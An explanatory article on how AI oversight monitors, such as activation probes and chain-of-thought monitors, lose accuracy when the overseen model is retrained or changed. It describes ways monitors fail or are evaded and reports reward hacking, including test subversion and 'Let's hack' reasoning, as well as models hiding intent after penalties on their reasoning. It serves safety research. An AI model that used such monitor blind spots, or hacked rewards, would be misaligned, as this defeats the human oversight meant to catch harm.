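# Oversight methods that assume the monitored AI system stays the same

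## What an oversight method takes as fixed

Oversight of an AI system means checking what it does, or is likely to do, and acting when the check finds something harmful. Developers now leave much of this checking to software because their AI systems produce far more than people could read. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one such program, which examines each session of OpenAI's coding agents (AI models that write and run software with little supervision) after it ends. The program checks the agents' tool use and reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

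A monitor is the program, model or person that checks an AI, and the overseen system is the AI being checked. Before anyone relies on a monitor, someone tests how well it works on one version of the overseen system, at one time. The developer may later retrain the system, give it new tools or put it to new uses. Anyone who still relies on the old test results is then making the stability assumption, which is that whatever the test measured on the overseen system still holds.

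Several other methods rest on the same premise. Developers test models before release and use AI judges to grade other models' work. Some write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers who plan for AI systems that might resist oversight often give the monitoring to a trusted model, which is usually weaker and which they assume will not work against them. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a typical design in which the trusted model reads part of the stronger system's behaviour and scores how suspicious it is. A high score triggers an audit or makes the stronger system try again.

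### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors give each case a numerical score and flag every case above a threshold that the operator picks. Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

In the tests of agent monitors in *SafetyDrift* (2026), lowering the threshold caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. A plain keyword monitor in the same tests detected 44.7% of violations. It could flag only the step where the agent called a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

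Those tests used 72 recorded runs, 34 of them harmless. One false alarm among the harmless runs is a rate of 3%, so the tests cannot distinguish a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 1%. For a system that takes a million actions daily, that difference is about 9,000 false alarms a day.

### Recall depends on the cases

A monitor's "95% recall" depends on the cases it was tested on as well as on the monitor. Medicine has made the mistake of treating a similar measure, sensitivity, as a property of the test alone. Sensitivity is usually defined as the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, and *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that this definition doesn't specify which population those people come from. The population matters because disease is milder in some populations than in others. *Sensitivity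 is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* presents evidence of this effect on sensitivity in the diagnosis of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the size of the problem with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In a second study, which uses the same test on the general population, the recall is 72% and the false-positive rate is 8%. If one in ten patients with symptoms has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's.

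Every measurement has some error, which is most likely to misclassify cases near the cut-off. Hospital patients tend to be clearly ill or clearly well, so few of them are near it. The figures come from simulation, but Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (pooled studies) of real tests. About a third of these showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate the test appeared. They advise evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it.

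Testing a monitor on blatant examples of sabotage has the same problem as the hospital study. The developer can also change the population after the test by updating the overseen AI system, a complication that doctors rarely face.

For an AI system, the counterpart of a patient population is the behaviour distribution: how often the system does each kind of thing, over the inputs it receives. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) sets this out formally. Let ρ(x) be the frequency with which input x arrives, and π(y | x) the probability that the model answers it with y. The behaviour distribution is then the product

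P(x, y) = ρ(x) · π(y | x).

A tester who scores responses from another source is testing a different function instead of π, so the result gives only a loose guarantee about the model unless the two functions match.

Recall depends on this distribution. If we sort harmful actions into kinds, with w the share of harmful actions that belong to each kind and r the share of that kind that the monitor flags, then recall is the sum of w · r over all kinds. The r values describe the monitor and the w values describe the overseen system, so a change in the w values can change recall even if the monitor stays the same.

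### A million actions a day

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a system's harmful actions. Then an update shifts a fifth of those actions to a kind that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. The monitor's recall falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 20 |
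| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All alarms | about 1,095 | about 1,080 |

Misses have quadrupled, but the operator sees only 15 fewer alarms a day, out of nearly 1,100. The number of false alarms varies by about 32 from day to day through chance alone (roughly the square root of 1,000, if the actions are independent). The accumulated shortfall would reach twice the random variation after about 18 days, by which time the monitor would have missed about 270 more harmful actions. Even that estimate assumes that nothing else changed. A fall in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.0985% would also remove 15 alarms a day.

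Human review of every alarm makes the change easier to see, because reviewers can count the confirmed harmful actions, which fall from 95 to 80 a day. But they could easily misread the drop, because there would also be 80 confirmed alarms if the monitor's recall were still 95% and the system had become better behaved, with 84 harmful actions a day. To tell whether the monitor got worse or the system improved, someone has to examine the actions that the monitor did not flag. The 20 misses are mixed in with almost 999,000 other unflagged actions, so a reviewer would read about 50,000 actions for each miss found.

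Hospitals face a similar difficulty with AI that predicts diagnoses and risks. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute it to a shortage of true labels, which are confirmed answers about each case. These labels arrive late or are expensive, and sometimes they never arrive. An average can also hide a steep decline in one subgroup, as the overall 80% hides the 20% here. The paper cites a finding that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

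### Four kinds of change

The example left open what the update was. Overseen systems change in four ways, and they differ in who would notice.

**New weights.** When a developer retrains a model, its weights (the numbers that training sets inside it) are replaced, and earlier descriptions of its behaviour may no longer apply. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a direct measurement of this effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples), gave it 120 of the training prompts again, and compared the new responses with the labels used in training. They found that 70% of the labels about predictions of behaviour still applied, compared with 34% of those about oversight. The responses had also become shorter, with the median in the oversight set falling from 462 words to 314. The percentages come from one training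 run and a small sample, so they will not carry over to other models, but they show how far ordinary fine-tuning can move a model from the labels that describe it. Monitors that read a model's internal state can become inaccurate in the same way, which *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) investigates.

Users of a commercial model may not know that it has been updated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may come from the ordinary randomness of a language model's output, which an outside user cannot easily separate from a real change in the model.

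New inputs, tools or memory can greatly change a model's behaviour distribution while its weights stay the same. The model might look up a stored document or recall a user's name from an earlier chat. A coding assistant that gained permission this week to change a live database can do things it could not do last week. A rule that calls for new tests whenever the model's version number changes would not trigger them in these cases.

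**Learning during use** changes a system's weights while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody attacked it or decided that it should. There is no single moment when it stops being the version that was tested. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that such learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models.

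A system can also change in response to being monitored or trained. If a developer trains it against a monitor's verdicts, training discourages the harmful actions that the monitor flags but not the ones it misses. The monitor's recall, the share of harmful actions it catches, is therefore expected to fall even if the system has no intent to deceive, whereas the other kinds of change could as easily raise recall as lower it. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss in how informative the reasoning was to a monitor, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this sort would make the reasoning less informative.

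### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify changes by how the data change. They use "distribution shift" as the general term for a difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it is later applied to. Here, X is the monitor's input and Y is the correct label, harmful or harmless.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to Shimodaira in 2000. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) expresses it as a difference in P(X) between two data sets that have the same P(Y | X). Guan and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that learned from elderly patients and is then used on younger ones, with the same rules of diagnosis. Concept shift is a change in the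 relation between input and label, P(Y | X). Their example is a new clinical guideline under which a patient with the same measurements gets a different diagnosis.

The million-action example is a covariate shift, because how often each kind of action occurs has changed but how harmful it is has not. In a concept shift, the harmfulness of the same input changes. For example, a command to delete all files is harmless in a disposable test environment and ruinous on a company's server, but a monitor that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases.

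A change in inputs can in principle be detected without labels, although 20 altered actions in a million would be hard to notice, while detecting a change in the relation requires new labels. Dolin and colleagues observe that tests for covariate shift assume the relation has not changed, which usually cannot be verified without a separate test. The two kinds of change can also be hard to separate in real cases. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classes a general rise in wages as covariate shift, but if a given salary no longer indicates the same ability to repay, the relation has changed as well.

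### What a method can hold fixed

The stability assumption therefore covers several different premises, and most methods depend on more than one of four.

A method may treat the system's behaviour, the factor π(y | x) in the formula above, as fixed. Developers do this when they apply the result of a pre-release test to the model that people use months later. A method may also treat the mix of inputs, the factor ρ(x), as fixed. This happens when developers test a model on short questions and customers then give it week-long projects.

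A separate assumption is that the link between a signal and the behaviour it indicates stays fixed. Many monitors detect harm indirectly, through something that accompanies it, such as a pattern in the model's internal state or a sentence in its written reasoning. If that signal disappeared while the system kept doing the same harmful things at the same rate, the monitor's recall would fall.

The last premise is that the overlap between the monitor's errors and the system's stays the same. If a system and the AI monitor judging its work each get 10% of problems wrong, they could both be wrong on 1% of problems or on the full 10%, depending on whether the same problems are hard for both. Measuring each one's accuracy separately doesn't show how often they are wrong together, and a retrained system may come to share more of its monitor's mistakes.

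The obvious remedy is revalidation, which means measuring the monitor's performance again on the changed system before relying on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can carry over to a changed system. The survey separates this from whether the update worked, since "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update".

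### Common-mode failures and coupled faults

Engineers have long worried about overlapping errors. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) defines the term as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components in the same manner because of a single event or cause. A household with two smoke alarms has less protection than it thinks if both run on batteries from the same defective batch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites the 1979 Three Mile Island accident among events that involved failures from a common cause. Analysts who follow the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) check whether similar components share service conditions, an environment, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance.

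A coupled fault is a single cause that both worsens the overseen system's behaviour and weakens the monitor meant to catch it. It can occur even when there is only one safeguard, as when an electrical fault sets fire to a wall and also cuts the power to the smoke alarm. Nuclear engineers have a close equivalent, the "support system initiating event". The loss of cooling water, for instance, can force a reactor to shut down and also disable equipment that the shutdown depends on. The NRC's *Item C-13* lists a related hazard, the use of one sensor for both control and protection. If that sensor reads too low, the control system may drive the plant harder while the protection system detects no problem. A developer who uses one AI grader both to train a model and to monitor it creates a similar hazard.

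In the chemical industry, an independent protection layer must work independently of both the event that starts the accident and every other layer, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The first requirement rules out coupled faults, and the second rules out common-mode failures. Real plants often don't meet both requirements. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers, which share electricity, compressed air or cooling water but otherwise have separate components.

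Coupled faults are also harder to detect from the alarm figures. Suppose the update in the million-action example had raised harmful actions from 100 to 119 a day and lowered recall from 95% to 80%. Misses would rise from 5 to about 24 a day, but the reviewers would still confirm about 95 harmful actions a day.

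## Activation probes after the model is updated

Before a language model produces a word, it converts the text in front of it into long lists of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that simple probes were about as accurate as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. The probes needed almost no extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Google uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes.

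A probe is trained on the activations that one set of weights produces. Updating the model changes those activations but not the probe. The probe can then become a stale monitor, meaning an unchanged monitor that has lost accuracy because the system it oversees has changed.

### How a linear probe works

The most common probes are linear. At any one layer of the model (one of its successive stages of computation), the activation for a piece of text is a vector x of d numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, d is 4,096. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results to get a score:

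s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records their activations and picks the w and b that minimise

− Σ [ yᵢ log σ(s(xᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(s(xᵢ))) ],  with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The function σ turns a score into a probability, and the sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. Developers usually add a penalty for large probe weights. The model stays the same while the probe is trained.

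Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. If x moves at right angles to w, the score stays the same.

Nothing outside the model determines what that direction means. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs because later layers can adapt to whatever they receive from earlier ones. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested an extreme case in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by moving ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two separately trained models with the same number of layers and the same d. In their main tests, the transferred probes did no better than chance.

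An updated model resembles its predecessor much more than Mistral resembles Llama. The accuracy a frozen probe loses depends on how far the update has rotated the direction that carries the signal.

### A rotation in two dimensions

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1.

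Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Harmless requests cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (3, 0), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe then uses only the first number. A random harmful score exceeds a random harmless one by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

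Now an update rotates the harmful cluster by 60 degrees around the origin, to (1.5, 2.6). The clusters are still 3 standard deviations apart, but the distance along the probe's old direction is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5. The frozen probe's AUC falls to Φ(1.5/√2), about 0.86. A new probe trained on the updated model would point in the new direction and return to an AUC of 0.98.

| | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
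|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 75% |
| After, frozen probe | 0.86 | 20% |
| After, retrained probe | 0.98 | 75% |

Recall falls far more than AUC. The false-positive rate is still exactly 1% because the harmless cluster has not moved, so an operator who watched only the false alarms would have no reason to suspect that the probe had gotten worse.

### Which updates make probes stale

Evan Duan measured how often real updates have this effect in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026). Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways and scored the same test examples again. One kind of probe detected harmful prompts and another detected personal information. A third, the "refusal" probe, separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer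 process. The fourth detected high-stakes situations in prompts built from templates.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven were fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or a variant of it. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, so that the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Six of the seven came from three such corrections, which Duan ran first as separate add-ons and then merged into the weights. The seventh used QLoRA, which trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantized model.

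Duan tested each probe at six layers, in five versions trained on different subsets of the examples. The full design has 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520, and the rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that were not publicly available. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70. Only probes with a starting AUC of at least 0.75 were to count, and every probe met that threshold.

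| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
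| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast holds at any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, with large drops staying below 7% for quantization and above 35% for fine-tuning. Duan explains that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, which tends to preserve its activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. LoRA fine-tuning broke almost exactly the same probes whether the adapter was kept separate or merged into the model, so the cause is the change in the weights and not the way the model is run.

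The percentages are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent cells, because the five versions of a probe share most of their training examples and all the cells come from two models and four datasets. The figure for another model could easily be 20% or 70% instead of 43%.

The kind of probe mattered nearly as much as the kind of update. Across all updates, large drops affected 7.9% of refusal probes, 21.0% of high-stakes probes, 35.9% of harmfulness probes and 57.1% of privacy probes. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates taught the model to remove personal information from text, which may have altered the activations the privacy probe used. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probe largely intact, so retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe for it.

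That last result may not generalize. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same set of safe and unsafe prompts, and fine-tuned the models on a different collection of refusals. The AUC of their ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098 on average, so a developer can't assume that a refusal probe will stay accurate after the model is fine-tuned.

### Small losses in AUC, large losses in recall

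The harmfulness probes had a median AUC of 0.946 before the updates and lost a median of only 0.024 afterward, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The high-stakes probes lost more recall, 11.7 points, although their median AUC loss was smaller, at 0.014.

The geometry of the two-dimensional example explains most of this. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.946 corresponds to a recall of about 48% at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.922 to about 37%. AUC compares all pairs of harmful and harmless examples, and most of those pairs are easy to rank. A monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless cases needs a high threshold, and many harmful cases score only just above it. A slight fall in the harmful scores therefore drops many of them below the threshold.

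Duan's cut-off for a large drop is 0.05, so an update could remove a fifth of a monitor's catches without counting as one.

### Repair without new labels

A frozen probe could fail because the model no longer represents the property, or because it now represents it in another direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen ones had lost, so in most of these cells the signal had moved to another direction.

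Retraining requires labelled examples, which can be expensive. Duan's alternative, label-free realignment, needs only the old model, the new model and a set of unlabelled prompts. Each prompt is run through both models, and a fitting procedure finds a matrix A that maps the new model's activation x for each prompt as closely as possible onto the old model's. The monitor then computes w · (Ax) + b instead of w · x + b. Every probe at the same layer can use the same matrix.

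Duan tried this in 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if the probe regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical results were much better. Privacy probes, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Using random matrices or shuffling the pairs made the probes worse, so the benefit came from matching each prompt's two activations.

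Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model: the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. To be useful, the predictor has to beat a simple table of past averages. On families of updates it had never seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table. On an unfamiliar model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gap than the margin Duan had set in advance. The study had only two models, so the predictor had little chance to learn how models differ. It can help a developer decide which probes to test first, but not which ones to skip.

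### When the threshold no longer fits

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold. If an update added 1.3 to every score in the two-dimensional example, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold would rise from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then left the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 public model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them. When Mistral-7B was updated from its base version to its chat version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006.

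One test, between two releases of the Mistral chat model, had the opposite result. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, the false-positive rate fell by about 95%, and AUC fell by 0.004. Under Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale.

These two failures would look very different to an operator. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15% on a system with a million harmless actions a day, the operator would see 140,000 extra false alarms a day and could not overlook the problem. In the other failure, nearly all the false alarms would disappear, and the operator might conclude that the system had improved even though the monitor was missing twice as much as before. Only one of the 18 tests showed this second failure, which is too few to tell how common it is.

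The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second group, where most updates were to models that were already chat models, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what the operator of a deployed assistant would face. But Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between the groups, so they do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

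Realignment did not reliably solve this problem. Shire and Kim ran 27 tests, some on models they had fine-tuned themselves. One standard way of fitting the matrix left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. A simpler repair worked better. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target.

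The new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the recall. On one dataset, recall was 39.6% for Mistral's base model and 35.1% for its chat model with the new threshold. To measure recall, a developer still has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model, but can reuse the prompts from the original test.

### Probes built on relative positions

Another approach is to build the probe so that a rotation matters less. A relative representation describes an activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors. Bakker and Louizos compute each angle as

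θ(x, a) = arccos( x · a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖) )

and train the probe on the list of angles θ(x, a₁), …, θ(x, a_k) instead of on x. They tested a local version, which uses one layer, and a global version, which joins the activations of several layers before computing the angles.

The table gives the average losses in AUC, in hundredths, after fine-tuning on refusals. Each range covers four updates, which used LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 training examples.

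| Model | Ordinary probes | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

The global version lost far less performance than ordinary probes on both models. The local version made staleness worse on the larger model, losing 0.130 after one LoRA update, compared with 0.081 for ordinary probes.

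Anchors might help because an update that rotated all activations together would preserve the angles between them, provided that the anchors also went through the new model. Bakker and Louizos tested this by recomputing the anchors after each update. This often helped the local probes, but it made little difference to the global ones or made them worse. The global probes did well with anchors from the old model, even though a rotation would change the angles between those anchors and the new activations.

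The global probe's advantage may instead come from combining layers. That probe used six layers at once, while the figures for ordinary and local probes are averages over six single-layer probes. A fairer comparison would also give an ordinary probe all six layers.

Researchers can also use anchors to move a probe to a completely different model. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUC above chance in each type of task. But transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem were almost useless on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.52, although new probes trained on that model reached 0.79.

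### Larger models and heavier updates

These results support the optimistic view that updates move the signal but rarely erase it, and that it can be found again with little effort. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion weights and from fairly light fine-tuning.

The best evidence from larger models suggests that probes can still work after a heavy update. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a distilled version. The developer had fine-tuned the distilled version on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model, a much heavier update than Duan's. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only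 −0.011 to +0.027.

For the distilled models, the two-dimensional example predicts from the cosine of the rotation that a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but Tsatsos measured 88% to 98%. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and do not scatter equally in all of them. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's direction, where it does not affect the score. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

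The reason Duan's probes lost so much more performance after lighter updates is less clear. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the layer where probes worked best, while Duan tested six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC losses of up to 0.106, so choosing the layer carefully may prevent many of the failures Duan counted. The studies also differ in their data and training, and no experiment has separated these factors.

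A small update can also have a large effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25. Training on safety data moved the rate 5 to 7 times as far as training on general instructions did. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that developers who fine-tune a model to make it safer should be especially quick to recheck its safety probes.

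### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its own attempts. Its effect on probes seems to range from almost nothing to complete failure. Tsatsos left it out of his main tests because the available checkpoints' activations were almost perfectly aligned with the base model's (a cosine of at least 0.9998). Shire and Kim cite a study that followed frozen probes in two small models through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning. Most of the decline in the probes' performance had already occurred after supervised fine-tuning.

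A far worse result comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. The paper mainly studies training that includes a deception probe, but one comparison used ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty from any probe. After that training, the AUC of "off-domain" deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376, as the blogger bigsnarfdude points out in *The Probe Went Silent* (2026).

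An AUC below 0.5 means the probe ranked deceptive cases below honest ones more often than not. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to only 0.624, so a change of sign doesn't fully explain the poor result. The result may differ from those for Tsatsos's checkpoints because this training could teach a model to cheat, which is close to what the probes were supposed to detect.

### Probes in production

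Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes mainly on changes in the inputs, with the model's weights fixed. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the few harmful words in a long prompt hardly affected the average. A probe that took its highest score over any ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) missed 3.0% of the long ones. A probe can therefore fail without any update to the model, but these tests didn't measure how Google's probes perform when Gemini changes.

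Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model that reads the prompt. The probe classifies the clear cases alone and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one configuration, to the language model. This protects against some, but not all, of an outdated probe's errors. If the probe in the two-dimensional example cleared every request with a score below 1 and passed on the rest, it would clear 2% of harmful requests before the update and 31% after the 60-degree rotation.

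### When the old distinction is not the one that matters

Most probes in the update studies classify prompts. A prompt that asks for a bomb recipe is just as harmful after an update as before, so the old labels remain correct. Overseers usually care more about what the model does, which an update can change. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

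A more basic limitation is that realignment fits the matrix to make each prompt's new activation resemble its old one, even if the model's response to that prompt has become harmful. With enough such prompts in the fitting data, realignment could hide the change that the monitor ought to detect.

Even a perfectly realigned probe would draw only the distinction it was originally trained on. Suppose a developer trained a probe to separate requests for malware from ordinary programming requests, and the updated model starts deleting failing tests when asked to fix a bug. The request is still ordinary, so the realigned probe would correctly score it as harmless. To catch the deletions, the developer would need to train a new probe on labelled examples of that behaviour.

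## Chain-of-thought monitoring when training changes the reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Like the activations that a probe reads, this text comes from partway through the model's work, but it is mostly in ordinary language. A second language model can therefore read it and score how suspicious it looks, without any special training.

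OpenAI tried chain-of-thought monitoring on a coding agent that had to make a program pass all its unit tests (small automatic checks). The monitor was very successful at flagging runs in which the agent subverted the tests instead of fixing the program. Earning a reward this way, without doing the intended task, is known as reward hacking. It is often explicit in models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples from such reasoning.

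A chain-of-thought monitor relies on the system reasoning differently when it does something harmful, in a way that the monitor can recognize. Further training can weaken this link between reasoning and behaviour while the monitor stays the same.

### Why the text can reveal behaviour

One of two reasons Korbak and colleagues give to expect a link is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing anything down. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information from earlier layers to later ones as they produce each token. Results from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. People can usually follow this text because models first learn language from human writing.

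The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning from habit, even on tasks they could do without it. This is weaker protection, because a change in training could remove the habit without making the model less capable. Korbak and colleagues think it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from habit.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text, and the part that would reveal misbehavior may be missing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. Some harmful actions also take very little reasoning, such as deleting a database, which an agent with permission can do with one command.

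### How training can loosen the link

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The reasoning can then contain whatever helps the model reach a good answer, including plans a user would object to. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can change.

Training changes the reasoning most directly when it rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. Training then favours text that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model penalized for mentioning a shortcut can stop mentioning it and still take it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that such training doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure of this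 kind on the most advanced reasoning models.

Rewarding a model's output can also affect its reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. Training that makes answers look good to a grader may make the reasoning look good too. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings, which developers then use to train other models.

A slower change comes from training on less human-written data. Earlier models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated, while reasoning models learn increasingly from automatic rewards for correct results. These rewards do not favor readable text. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English. The text might still determine what the model does, but a monitor that could not understand it would miss signs of harm in it.

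New architectures could remove the written chain of thought. Researchers have built models that carry out long series of steps in their activations, which would leave a chain-of-thought monitor with little text to check.

A developer can look up whether a training run included a length penalty, but pressure that reaches the reasoning through shared weights isn't listed in any training setting, so someone has to measure its effect.

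### How OpenAI measures monitorability

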